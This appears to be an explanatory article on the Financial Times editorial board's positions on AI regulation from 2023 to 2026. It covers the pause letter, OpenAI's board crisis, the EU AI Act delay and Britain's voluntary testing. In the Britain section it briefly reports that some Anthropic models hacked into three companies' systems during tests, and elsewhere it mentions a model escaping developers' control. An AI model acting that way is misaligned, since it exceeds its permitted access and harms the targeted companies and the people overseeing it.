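# The Financial Times editorial board on AI regulation and risk

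## The Financial Times leader column and its record on AI

The *Financial Times* (FT) is a British daily newspaper that covers business, finance and politics for an international readership. Its leaders, like those of other British papers, are unsigned editorials that state the newspaper's own position. They appear under the heading The FT View, with "The editorial board" in place of a writer's name. Since 2023, when ChatGPT had just made generative AI a mass-market product, the leaders have repeatedly discussed how governments should regulate AI, whether developers should pause or slow down, and who should check the most capable systems before their release.

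The Japanese media group Nikkei has owned the FT since 2015, when it bought the paper from Pearson for £844mn. The FT is economically liberal and politically centrist to centre-right. In its leader before the British general election of July 2024, the paper said it had no party allegiance and believed in "liberal democracy, free trade, private enterprise and an outward-looking ...", according to Belga News Agency's *Influential media back Labour in UK general election*. It still backed Labour, while complaining of the party's "fervour for regulation". *General election 2024 endorsements* (Ponsford, Tobitt and Maher, 2024) counted the FT among the previously Conservative-supporting titles that switched.

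### Who decides the line

Little is public about how the FT arrives at a position. The clearest short statement is in *Andrew Hill*, a biography of the paper's senior business writer by the speakers' agency Leigh Bureau, which identifies Hill as a member of the Editorial Board, "which decides the newspaper's editorial line". Readers mostly know the board's members for other work. Philip Stephens, for instance, was director of the board while also chief political commentator with a weekly column, according to Oak Lawn Library Friends' *Philip Stephens*.

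Leader writers draft the editorials. Jonathan Ford became chief leader writer in January 2010, and RSA's *Jonathan Ford* mentions an earlier spell on Lex, the paper's column of financial analysis. Both profiles are some years old, and other people may now hold the jobs they describe. They show that the same journalists can write in the paper's voice, in Lex's and in their own.

The editor, Roula Khalaf, has final responsibility for what the paper publishes. In 2020 she withdrew a signed opinion article about President Emmanuel Macron's policy towards French Muslims, and defended the decision by saying the article contained factual errors. The article was by a correspondent and was not a leader, but its withdrawal shows the extent of an editor's authority over the comment pages.

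A leader comes with no record of a vote or of dissent, so outside readers comparing leaders written three years apart have little beyond the published text to explain a change of tone. The board may have changed its mind, a different person may have written the later leader, or the same principles may have led to a different conclusion because events had changed.

On paper, the FT's owner, Nikkei, has no part in the leader column. The *FT Editorial Code of Practice* (2024) calls for "unfettered editorial freedom" and for journalists to be, and to be seen to be, free from proprietorial interference. Nikkei promised complete editorial independence when it took over the paper. More than 200 FT journalists reminded the new owners of that promise in a statement that Press Gazette published.

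### Leaders and the rest of the FT's comment on AI

Most of what the FT publishes about AI policy is not the paper's own view, since a signed column represents only its author. One example is *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, which the FT columnist Simon Kuper wrote in spring 2026. Kuper argues from past cases in which harm took years to recognise, regulation came later still, and companies fought it. The American scientist Eunice Newton Foote showed in 1856 that carbon dioxide could warm the planet, British scientists linked cigarettes to cancer in the 1950s, and governments are only now starting to restrict children's use of social media. Kuper therefore expects a few AI laboratories to make the important decisions. This is a gloomy forecast about how governments will behave, not a recommendation by Kuper or the editorial board that they leave AI alone.

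Lex is harder to tell apart from the leader column, because it also often speaks as an institution. *It is time AI started to play by the rules*, a Lex note from June 2025, defended a New York bill that would require large developers to plan against mass casualties or large financial losses, withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk, and report incidents to the state within three days. The note conceded that such laws have flaws and could slow innovation, but still preferred them to doing nothing. It closed by appealing to shareholders, citing Lehman Brothers and AIG as warnings. The note could pass for a leader except for the phrase "Lex has learned", which accompanies a scoop about a lobby group that wanted to exempt any developer with $50bn or less in AI revenue.

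Guest articles come from people outside the paper, often with a stake in the subject. In April 2023 the FT published a long essay by the technology investor Ian Hogarth on what Hogarth called "God-like AI", meaning systems far more capable than people and able to improve themselves. Hogarth wanted significant government regulation and a plan to turn the leading laboratories into something like Cern, the physics centre that European governments run jointly. In the essay, Hogarth disclosed a small shareholding in the AI company Anthropic, among other interests. Two months later Hogarth became chair of the British government's new AI taskforce. Despite the disclosure, one reader who shared the essay online took Hogarth for an FT journalist until another reader corrected the mistake.

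That mistake is easy to make, especially because few people outside the paywall see the original page with its heading and byline. They see a copy or an entry in someone else's list. Female Invest, an investing site, reprinted Kuper's column with the FT's name and copyright notice but without Kuper's name. The FT's Chinese edition carried the Lex note without a Lex label in the headline.

Aggregators do the same on a larger scale. *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the newspaper comment index QOSHE, lists 44 FT pieces on AI dated between 4 March and 17 June 2026 and credits them all to "Financial Times". Only seven are leaders. The rest are 34 columns and guest articles, two Big Reads (the paper's long reported features) and a Lex analysis of data-centre spending. Anyone who picked one of the 44 at random and wrote "the FT argues" would be wrong about five times in six.

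Attributing opinion articles without the FT View label to the editorial board could lead to significant errors. On 4 June 2026 the paper ran an article by Javier Milei, Argentina's president, against premature regulation of AI. Six days later it ran a column in favour of a technological disarmament pact between the United States and China. Neither carried the label, and they could hardly both be the paper's policy.

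### The AI leaders since 2023

The table below lists leaders on AI that carry the paper's label, plus three pieces from 2023 that have the form of a leader but appear on the open web without the label. Dates for 2025 and 2026 come from QOSHE's indexes and may differ by a day from the FT's. The standfirst, the one-line summary under the headline, is paraphrased. The last column shows how much of each piece can be read without a subscription.

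| Date | Title | Standfirst (paraphrased) | Label | Open text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI needs superintelligent regulation | None in the reprint | None | Full |
| Late 2023 | How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis | AI can help markets, but it also brings risks to stability that need managing | None | Full |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's turbulent weekend | None in the reprint | None | Opening only |
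| 13 November 2025 | The EU needs to rethink its AI rules | Rules that are too heavy may leave Europe trailing America and China | Editorial Board | Title and standfirst |
| 2 January 2026 | Three questions AI needs to answer | The main task of the year will be to judge what AI is good for and how it can make money | Editorial Board | Title and standfirst |
| 13 March 2026 | Iran and the rising perils of AI in warfare | The world urgently needs to restrict weapons that can kill without human control | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
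| 17 April 2026 | The risks of Mythos are no myth | The US relies too heavily on self-regulation by AI companies | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
| 1 May 2026 | The irresistible rise of authorial AI | People will have to adapt to AI prose and its oddities | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
| About 22 May 2026 | To infinity and beyond, with the SpaceX IPO | Small investors now have a direct way to back AI, though with reservations | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
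| 27 May 2026 | Preventing a 'Chernobyl moment' in AI | A presidential order on testing the most advanced models would be an important start | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
| 5 June 2026 | The ethical dilemmas of AI | The right response to AI depends on handling what nobody yet knows about it | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
| 10 June 2026 | Trump's AI fund idea is good politics, but bad economics | Schemes to spread the proceeds of technology may do more harm than good | The FT View | Title and standfirst |
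| 16 June 2026 | The White House's capricious controls on Anthropic | Unclear policymaking in Washington could hold AI back | The FT View | Title and standfirst |

The three pieces from 2023 need some care. Today in the Markets' *AI needs superintelligent regulation* is a reprint with no byline or date. It refers to the White House's meeting with AI company bosses as having happened the previous week, which places it in the second week of May 2023. It never uses "I", and it moves from a problem to a list of things that governments and companies should do, as a leader normally does. The site's reprint of *OpenAI’s turbulent weekend*, about the sacking of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has a similar tone.

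The third article is the least certain to be a leader. The Financial Times' *How to prevent AI from provoking the next financial crisis* discusses a warning from Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that an AI-driven crash was almost unavoidable without intervention. It calls for regulators in different sectors to work together and to examine the few underlying systems on which many financial firms may come to rely. The Chinese edition that carries it labels some other articles as FT editorials but not this one. This is only slight evidence that it isn't a leader, because the same edition also left the label off the Lex note.

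The ten labelled leaders are securely identified, but their content is uncertain because a standfirst gives the direction of an argument without its steps. The leader of 10 June, for example, plainly opposes President Donald Trump's idea of a fund to share the gains from AI and calls it bad economics, but the standfirst does not specify the board's economic objection. The leader of 1 May appears resigned to machine-written prose as a fact of working life. The FT's own newsroom had been stricter. Its 2024 code bars journalists from using generative AI to write article text unless an internal panel approves an exception.

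The table is a minimum record of the board's leaders on AI. It has no entries for 2024, most of 2025 or the months after June 2026 because the indexes don't cover those dates, so the gaps are not evidence that the board was silent. Subject indexes also miss some leaders. QOSHE's *Financial Times*, a general list of the paper's comment, files the leader on the SpaceX share sale under stock market flotations, so that leader doesn't appear on the AI page.

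In the periods the indexes cover, the board seems to have paid more attention to AI over time. QOSHE's *The Editorial Board* lists 50 leaders from early November 2025 to early January 2026. Two are about AI, and one of those deals more with business models and uses than with risk. From mid-March to mid-June 2026, about fourteen weeks, there were seven leaders on AI, or eight counting one on SpaceX. The numbers are small, but that is more than double the earlier rate, and several of the later leaders concern danger: weapons, a model with alarming hacking abilities, and the prospect of an AI Chernobyl.

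### The FT's ties to AI companies

The FT also does business with the industry its editorial board writes about. On 29 April 2024, the paper and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a partnership and licensing agreement. The companies said that ChatGPT would show users attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles with links to the originals, that OpenAI would use FT journalism to make its models more useful, and that the two would develop AI products for FT readers together. The FT had already bought access to the business version of ChatGPT for its staff. The companies did not say how much money was involved.

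The editorial code has many rules on conflicts of interest, nearly all of them about individuals. Journalists must tell a senior editor before they write or make editorial decisions about investments in which they know they have a significant financial interest. Staff must list their holdings in a register that only a few editors and the paper's complaints officials can see. These rules would cover a leader writer who owned shares in an AI company, but they do not cover a contract between the FT as a business and OpenAI. The code also does not require articles about OpenAI to mention such a contract.

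The 2023 leaders came before the agreement and had nothing to disclose. Readers without a subscription can't tell whether the leaders of 2025 and 2026 disclose it, because a disclosure would appear in the body of the article. Two other FT pieces published after the deal offer weak evidence of the paper's practice. The Lex note of June 2025 discusses OpenAI's o3 model and names the company among those a lobbyist's exemption would spare, and Kuper's column opens with Altman. Neither mentions the agreement in its republished form, though the reprints may have dropped a disclosure that FT subscribers saw.

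There is also no obvious sign that the money has bought favourable coverage. The Lex note attacked an exemption that would have helped OpenAI, and the leader of 17 April 2026 criticised America's reliance on the industry to police itself. But readers can only weigh a commercial interest they know about, and the paper could easily disclose it in a line at the foot of each leader on OpenAI or its rivals.

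## The 2023 leaders on AI rules, a moratorium and OpenAI's board

*AI needs superintelligent regulation*, published by the FT in May 2023, set out a general scheme for regulating AI. Six months later, *OpenAI's turbulent weekend* drew a harsher conclusion about the companies building it. Both are probably leaders, though neither freely available copy is labelled as one. AllSides, a site that sorts news by political leaning, listed the May piece on 17 May as opinion and named no author. The November piece must date from about Monday 20 November, because its writer knew of that day's staff revolt at OpenAI but not how the crisis ended two days later.

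### The case for rules

In May the FT began with the benefits of AI, such as better diagnosis, faster research and more efficient power grids. It then warned that abuses such as discrimination, disinformation and fraud were multiplying, and that a backlash against them could deprive society of those benefits. It concluded that governments should regulate quickly, but in proportion to the risk.

A business reader could accept this case without being much afraid of AI. It applies less well to harms that provoke no backlash because nobody notices them or they haven't happened yet. The leader doesn't mention people losing control of advanced systems, although that fear was already prominent in spring 2023.

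The FT proposed that the industry agree on common principles of transparency, accountability and fairness, under which, for example, no company would pass off a chatbot as a person. It called for existing regulators to adapt their rules to AI in fields including employment, consumer markets, privacy and competition. It also wanted government agencies and universities to build technical expertise, to reduce what it called "industrial capture", in which officials come to depend on the companies they are meant to oversee.

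None of these steps required a dedicated AI regulator. Companies would also act first, and the leader proposed no penalty for a company that ignored the common principles. But the FT did not think the three steps were enough, and suggested that governments also consider official approval before AI is used in a few life-and-death areas, and a system for correcting faults in consumer products once they are discovered. It thought neither regime would be adequate alone.

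### Approval before use

The model for approval was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company normally tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals, then in trials on people, and gives the FDA the results. Reviewers assess whether the drug works for its stated purpose and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Because they weigh the two, they may accept side effects in a cancer treatment that they would never accept in a headache pill. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

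Much of the agency's power comes from this control over market entry, according to *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies. The institute contrasts this control with the fines that regulators impose on technology companies after the event, which rich firms can plan for as a yearly expense. A drug company can't pay to sell a drug that the agency has refused to approve.

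The leader would have applied preapproval to algorithms in healthcare, the judicial system and the military. The requirements are fairly clear for a program that reads medical scans. Its developer would have to show that it finds tumours reliably, without too many false alarms, in patients like those the hospital treats. The AI Now Institute would go further and have developers explain how a system works, what problem it addresses and what benefits it offers. Developers of the largest models would find this difficult because they have a limited understanding of how the models reach their answers, so trial results would have to count for more.

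Unlike a drug, software also changes after approval. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a fresh review. Military AI raises another difficulty, because its regulator would be one part of a government checking another, often in secret, whereas the FDA is a public body that checks private companies. The leader does not discuss either problem.

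Critics of approval regimes worry more about how the regimes change over time. Roots of Progress' *Who regulates the regulators?* describes a common pattern. Officials introduce a review to prevent some harm, another harm gets through, and everyone concludes that the review was too lenient. After enough rounds, the process blocks more good than harm. The essay quotes an estimate that the boards that vet American medical research save a handful of lives a year while causing 10,000 to 100,000 deaths through delay. The estimate covers research boards, not the FDA, and its range is so wide that it can only be a rough guess. Still, the objection matters for the FT, which supported regulating AI to protect the technology's benefits. Limiting preapproval to a few critical areas was a sensible precaution against this problem.

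The limit has a drawback, because the leader tied approval to the area in which people use a system and not to what the system can do. Under this scheme OpenAI could have released a much more powerful successor to GPT-4, its leading model at the time, without approval. A hospital would have needed approval to diagnose patients with it, but a criminal's use of the same model to write malicious software would have fallen outside the FT's critical areas.

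Others drew different conclusions from the comparison with drugs. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a 2023 congressional hearing that he wanted an FDA-like regime for any large-scale deployment of AI. *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*, a guest article in the Financial Times, discussed the national security risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and called on governments to make safety testing compulsory. The article is not the board's view, but it shows that the FDA comparison can justify checking a model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

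### Governance by accident

For consumer products, the FT preferred a more flexible approach, which it called "governance by accident" and credited with large improvements in air safety. After a crash, investigators work out the cause, and if they find a design fault, aviation authorities can order every airline that flies the same type of aircraft to inspect, repair or ground it.

An equivalent for AI would need many rules and powers that did not exist in 2023. Companies would need a duty to report serious failures and keep records of what their systems had done. Investigators would need access to those records, and an authority would need the power to order changes from every developer whose product had the same flaw. Those changes would also have to reach copies already in use, which is hardest where a developer has published a model for anyone to download.

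The approach works only if people can detect the fault, somebody reports it, and the damage is limited enough for others to learn from it. The leader's example, the self-driving car, meets these conditions well. A crash is visible, the police and insurers hear about it, and the manufacturer can send a fix to the whole fleet.

Many of the abuses that worried the FT leave much less evidence than an air crash does. If a recruitment program wrongly rejects older applicants, each of them sees one rejection and has no reason to suspect a pattern. The FT warned in the leader that companies could use AI in "diffuse, invisible and ubiquitous ways", which is a serious problem for a system that relies on somebody noticing an accident first. Regular audits could find some of these faults, but the regulator would then be looking for trouble in advance, so the comparison with air crashes would no longer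 explain much.

Even in aviation, regulators do not always learn from the first accident. After a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the American regulator ordered changes to the flight manual but left the aircraft in service. Less than five months later, a second 737 Max crashed in Ethiopia with a similar fault in its flight-control system, bringing the total deaths to 346. Authorities around the world grounded the type only after the second crash.

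The unlabelled Financial Times article on AI and financial crises describes how AI could also fail in many places at once. Many banks and funds could come to depend on models from a few technology companies, and those models could lead them all to make the same trade at the same moment, much as financial institutions crowded into subprime mortgages before 2008. Supervisors might not see the danger coming, because they would struggle to find out what data the models relied on. The article therefore criticised an American proposal of July 2023 that concentrated on the individual models of brokers and advisers. It called for existing regulators to work together, which fits poorly with the May leader's plan for them to adapt their own rules. Because the article's status is uncertain, however, the difference does not show that the board changed its mind.

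The most serious objection to governance by accident concerns failures that would leave regulators no chance to write new rules afterwards. Regulators could still write rules after a financial crash, though it would do great damage. But if a model helped someone start a deadly pandemic, or escaped its developers' control, the first accident might do so much harm that an order to correct the fault would come too late.

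In the leader's defence, it kept preapproval for critical uses alongside correction after accidents, and said that neither would be enough alone. Aviation also combines the two, since an airliner needs a regulator's certificate before it carries passengers. This is a good answer for dangers that come with a known use, such as an unreliable medical program. But the FT's scheme would have left a general-purpose model sold to consumers to correction after the event, even if the model's abilities were dangerous in themselves.

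### The call for a moratorium

In March 2023 researchers and technologists had proposed a much more direct response. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 signatories when Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including Marcus's.

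The May leader discussed a moratorium in two sentences. It said, without naming the letter, that several leading researchers had called for one, but that pauses were "pointless" unless governments could put clearer rules in place.

This criticism was not quite fair, because the letter had also demanded rules. It called for developers and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, and for outside auditors to check that companies followed them. It also asked for new regulatory authorities, tracking of the most capable systems and of large stocks of computing power, certification, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The leader mentioned none of these demands, some of which went well beyond the FT's own proposals.

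The FT nevertheless had a point about timing. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) accepted that the institute's governance programme would take longer than six months. A pause of that length would have ended with most of the rules unwritten, and the laboratories would have resumed their race under much the same conditions. The institute answered that a pause could create the political will for regulation. It also thought that the laboratories might welcome one, since each felt pressure to keep going while its competitors did. Both claims seem plausible, but neither guarantees that rules would follow, and the letter did not require rules to be in place before the pause ended.

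Despite the word "pointless", the two sides both wanted binding rules and outside scrutiny, and expected careful regulation to help the technology in the end. The FT closed its leader by comparing regulation to the brakes that let a car take corners faster. The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on safety rules. It argued that biotechnology advanced more quickly afterwards.

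The FT and the letter disagreed about what should happen until rules were in place. The letter said developers should build more powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the risks were manageable, so the lack of rules was a reason to stop. The FT was willing to let development continue while governments caught up. That was reasonable if the main dangers were fraud and discrimination, which governments can correct later, but much riskier if the first serious failure could be catastrophic. The leader did not say why the FT thought such a failure unlikely, or whether it had considered one.

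### OpenAI's turbulent weekend

The laboratories did not pause, and OpenAI, the best known of them, nearly collapsed in November 2023. On Friday 17 November its directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The company said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2023). Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day.

The directors had this power because of OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity. Leading models proved too expensive for a non-profit to build, so OpenAI added a business that could take money from investors and left the non-profit board in charge of it. Microsoft, the largest backer, had committed $13bn, much of it as computing power, but got little warning of the dismissal.

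By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and several senior researchers, and most of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter calling for the board to resign. The leader reported more than 500 signatures, and the total later reached 745. One signatory was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped remove Altman three days earlier. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November, and all but one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

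The FT blamed both sides. In the text reprinted by Today in the Markets, it accepted that the directors might have had good reasons for firing Altman, and said his work on a separate AI chip venture raised obvious concerns about conflicts of interest. But it said the directors had failed to explain themselves to employees and investors, which left them open to the same charge they had made against Altman. The editorial also described a struggle between a "safety tribe" around Sutskever and a commercial one that wanted to move faster. Later accounts put more weight on trust. Helen Toner, one of the four directors, said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT.

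From this the FT concluded more generally that if the developers of such powerful technology could not govern themselves, they "should expect to be governed". The tone was sharper than in May, when the paper had asked the industry to take the first step by agreeing on principles. But "expect" could be a demand or merely a forecast, and the leader didn't say what the new rules should require.

One company's failure is also limited evidence about an industry. OpenAI's structure was unusual, as the leader acknowledged, and a reader could have concluded that AI companies just needed better boards. But the case is stronger because OpenAI had gone further than most to protect its mission from commercial pressure. Its directors had full legal authority over the chief executive, yet they lost within five days to employees and investors whose money and careers depended on the business. Two of those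 directors later argued that self-governance could not reliably withstand the profit motive.

Other commentators saw the same weakness. Chatham House's *The drama at OpenAI* (2023) described the weekend as a reminder of how few people decide where AI is going and how fast. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, cited the turmoil as evidence of the limits of self-regulation and proposed rules for the most capable models in particular.

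The FT also moved some way in that direction. It hoped that the AI safety institutes Britain and the United States had promised around the Bletchley Park summit earlier that month would soon be examining frontier models, the most capable of their time. This was a new kind of scrutiny for the FT to support, since its May leader had wanted advance checks only on particular uses. An institute could not have settled the fight over Altman, but it could provide information about the models that did not depend on which faction controlled the company. The November leader did not say whether the institutes should be able to block a release.

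The FT was more guarded about taking advanced AI away from companies altogether. It said the crisis strengthened the case of those who wanted only scientists at an international, non-commercial institute like Cern to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Ian Hogarth had made a similar proposal in the paper that April. The FT reported the argument with some sympathy but did not adopt it, and the leader's history of OpenAI shows one obstacle. OpenAI started as a non-commercial research organisation and turned to investors when it could not pay for the computing power. Governments would need to pay those bills for an international institute for years, and to agree on how to stop private companies from continuing their own work.

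## The leaders on the EU AI Act and Britain's approach

In November 2023, the European Union was weeks away from agreeing a general law on AI, and Britain had decided not to rush into one. Two identifiable FT leaders deal with the policies that followed. One, from March 2025, opposed a British plan on copyright and is free to read in full. The other, from November 2025, argued that the EU should rethink its rules, but non-subscribers can see only its title and standfirst.

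Searches of the open web find no leader on the EU's political deal of December 2023, the other stages of the dispute over delaying the law, the Bletchley Park summit, the Paris summit or Labour's AI plan. The paper may have published such leaders behind its paywall.

### The EU AI Act and its early critics

The EU AI Act sorts systems by the risk they pose, as Wharton's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring and manipulation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, must meet requirements on risk management, data and transparency, and pass a conformity assessment (a check against those requirements) before they go on the market. Limited-risk systems have only transparency duties, and most others face little oversight. Separate rules cover general-purpose models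 such as those behind ChatGPT. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its bans have applied since February 2025 and its general-purpose rules since August 2025, while many of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026.

The AI Act's design began in 2020 with duties that depended on where people used a system, according to The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025). Then ChatGPT and similar models spread across every sector at once, and lawmakers had to add the general-purpose rules, a second layer based on what a model could do.

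Negotiators agreed on the law on 8 December 2023 after a final 37-hour round of talks. In *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, called it a launchpad for European start-ups. President Macron feared that it would put European companies behind American and Chinese ones. ANSA (2024) reported that Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, replied in an FT interview that the law would strengthen innovation and create "predictability and legal certainty".

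Legal certainty was the weak part of that answer. In July 2025 the chief executives of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mistral and other large European companies asked for a two-year pause because they found the rules unclear and overlapping. *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice*, a Financial Times news report, described how the Commission pressed on and published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Developers who sign agree to test their models for the risks the Act lists, and those with the most advanced models also agree to give outside evaluators access. The code, due in May, came out in July. Civil society groups thought Brussels had weakened it, while a trade body for technology companies still found it disproportionate.

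The FT printed a reader's reply to the executives, *Asimov’s assertions on AI were never more relevant* (2025). In it, Ekaterina Abramova of London Business School called their concerns about competitiveness valid, but said it was misguided to think that regulation is inherently obstructive.

### "The EU needs to rethink its AI rules"

The FT published its own view under this title on 13 November 2025, when the Act was also under pressure from abroad. Fortune (2025) had reported the week before that Meta and Alphabet had warned that the Act's broad definition of high-risk AI could discourage experiments and hurt smaller developers. US vice-president J.D. Vance had said at the Paris summit that excessive regulation could cripple the industry.

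The standfirst warned that too heavy a set of rules might leave Europe behind America and China. So the editorial board wanted the rules changed, at least partly for the sake of competitiveness. The freely available text does not show whether the board wanted a delay, a narrower definition of high risk or lighter duties, or what it thought of the rules for frontier models.

The paper's reporting does not fill that gap. An FT article that month quoted the lawyer Patrick Van Eecke, who thought the Commission's "fundamental error" was to treat AI as a product rather than as a process that keeps changing. Cooley's *How the EU Botched Its Attempt to Regulate AI* (2025), a notice from Van Eecke's law firm, records the quotation. Nothing shows that the board shared his criticism.

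Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, disputed the idea that regulation decides how well a region does in technology. Europe's share of global spending on high-tech research and development fell from 22% in 2003, when the United States had 55%, to 18% ten years later. EU data privacy rules took effect only in 2018, and the AI Act later still. Chinese AI companies also had to follow a growing set of complex rules, yet by one estimate their best models were only two months behind the American ones.

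These figures are good evidence that the Act didn't cause the gap, which opened long before the Act existed, but weaker evidence about whether the Act could widen it. A European start-up that can't work out which assessment its product needs has a problem regardless of what research budgets were in 2003.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

Six days after the leader, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay would cover AI in job applications, exams, health services, credit checks and policing, among other uses, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025).

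The Commission first wanted the starting date to depend on whether technical standards and tools were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to a Fudan University summary of the negotiations. The two institutions reached a provisional agreement in May 2026, and Parliament adopted the changes in June. The duties for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also banned systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent.

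In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo welcomed the new ban but thought the delay solved little. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following European standards, but the standards bodies have not finished writing them. She also found too few organisations qualified to carry out the assessments. A developer who couldn't comply in 2026 for lack of a standard might still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrives. The Commission's flexible date would not have removed this risk, because it had the same outer limit.

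Raposo complained partly that the Act required too much, which sounds close to the FT's standfirst. But Raposo wanted lawmakers to redesign the difficult provisions and regarded extra time as a poor substitute. *The Regulatory Review* had made a similar case ten days before the leader. The word "rethink" in the FT's title fits this criticism better than it fits a simple request for delay, though one word is weak evidence.

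### The Act beside the FT's ideas of May 2023

In May 2023 the FT suggested that AI be approved before use in a few critical areas, and that consumer products be corrected after accidents. The FT did not make the comparison with the Act that follows.

The Act's high-risk rules are its nearest equivalent to preapproval, since both require a check before a product is released. But a drug company has to convince a regulator, whereas the developers of most standalone high-risk systems assess their own products. The Act also covers hiring and education, which the FT did not name among its critical areas, and exempts purely military systems, which the FT wanted to include.

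Less of the Act resembles "governance by accident". Makers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and authorities can order them to fix or withdraw a product. The FT proposed applying this method mainly to consumer products, which the Act does not do, because much consumer AI falls outside the high-risk category.

The May 2023 leader contains nothing like the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, whatever people later use it for. This closes the gap that the FT's scheme left for powerful general-purpose models. Raposo objected that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold. Those developers are also the most likely to exceed it, so this seems a smaller fault than the missing standards.

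The delay therefore affected the part of the Act closest to what the FT had asked for in 2023. The general-purpose rules, which went beyond that request, took effect on time.

### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. It relies on existing regulators in fields such as competition and health and safety, and a government institute tests the most advanced models with the companies' consent. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this approach to a light-touch strategy that took shape after Britain left the EU. A July 2022 policy paper said the government should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. The government's own 2021 strategy had already warned that regulators might contradict one another or impose overlapping duties.

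The FT's May 2023 leader agreed with the government about relying on existing regulators, but went further in suggesting preapproval for critical uses.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, defended the policy in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), which he gave at the Royal Society on 26 October. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". According to the New Statesman, Sunak hoped that light rules and public investment would attract the European headquarters of large AI companies, and also wanted the summit at Bletchley Park to make Britain a world leader on regulating them.

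At the summit on 1 and 2 November, the EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, promised to work together on shared safety standards. Eleven of the participants, not including China, also made a non-binding agreement with eight leading AI companies to let regulators review products before release, as Heywood (2023) reported for the law firm Taylor Wessing. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to do such testing.

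The Guardian opposed Sunak's light touch in a leader that November. The closest comparison in the FT is its leader on OpenAI later that month, which looked forward to testing by the new safety institutes. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* defended Sunak's summit, arguing that it had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping".

Later events support both sides. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had early access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, as Sandle reported in *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. That is a considerable achievement for a voluntary scheme, but the access depends on the companies' goodwill. Narayan was speaking days after Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. He also said the government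 would look at regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public.

International agreement became harder after Bletchley. The Seoul summit of 2024 produced another ambitious declaration, but neither the United States nor Britain backed the more modest statement from Paris in February 2025. eTrade for all still called Paris a success because it moved attention from extreme risks towards innovation and the public good. Anyone who valued Bletchley for its concern with those risks would see that shift as a loss.

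Labour won the July 2024 election after promising to regulate the most powerful models. Its proposed bill would have made companies submit large language models to the institute for testing, according to City AM. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that the government had yet to act on the promise, and recommended a flexible regulator for the most advanced development. Ministers put more effort into growth. Their AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised twenty times more public computing capacity and a National Data Library, but Critch and Luke, in *What do we Know About Labour’s AI Policy, and will it Work?*, doubted that Britain had the energy supply and infrastructure for this. City AM reported in *Starmer’s Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* that by May 2026 ministers were resisting closer alignment with the EU's rules for fear of losing investment.

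### The leader on copyright

The National Data Library would not settle whether AI companies could train models on other people's books, music and journalism. In a consultation that closed on 25 February 2025, the government favoured letting AI companies use copyrighted work without permission unless the owner opted out. The Financial Times published *AI copyright wars need a market solution* about a week later. The headline in the paper's Chinese edition labels it an FT editorial, but the paper's English-only page does not.

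The FT welcomed the attempt to clarify the law but called the opt-out plan a mistake. The paper argued that it would overturn a centuries-old right and let technology companies absorb creators' work against their will and then compete with them. Creators would then have less reason to produce the material that future models need. The FT added that the EU already had an opt-out, with patchy systems for enforcing it.

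The FT proposed a market in which companies pay for permission before they train on a work. Governments would support industry-led transparency standards, and software to track licences. As in May 2023, it expected companies to do much of the work themselves.

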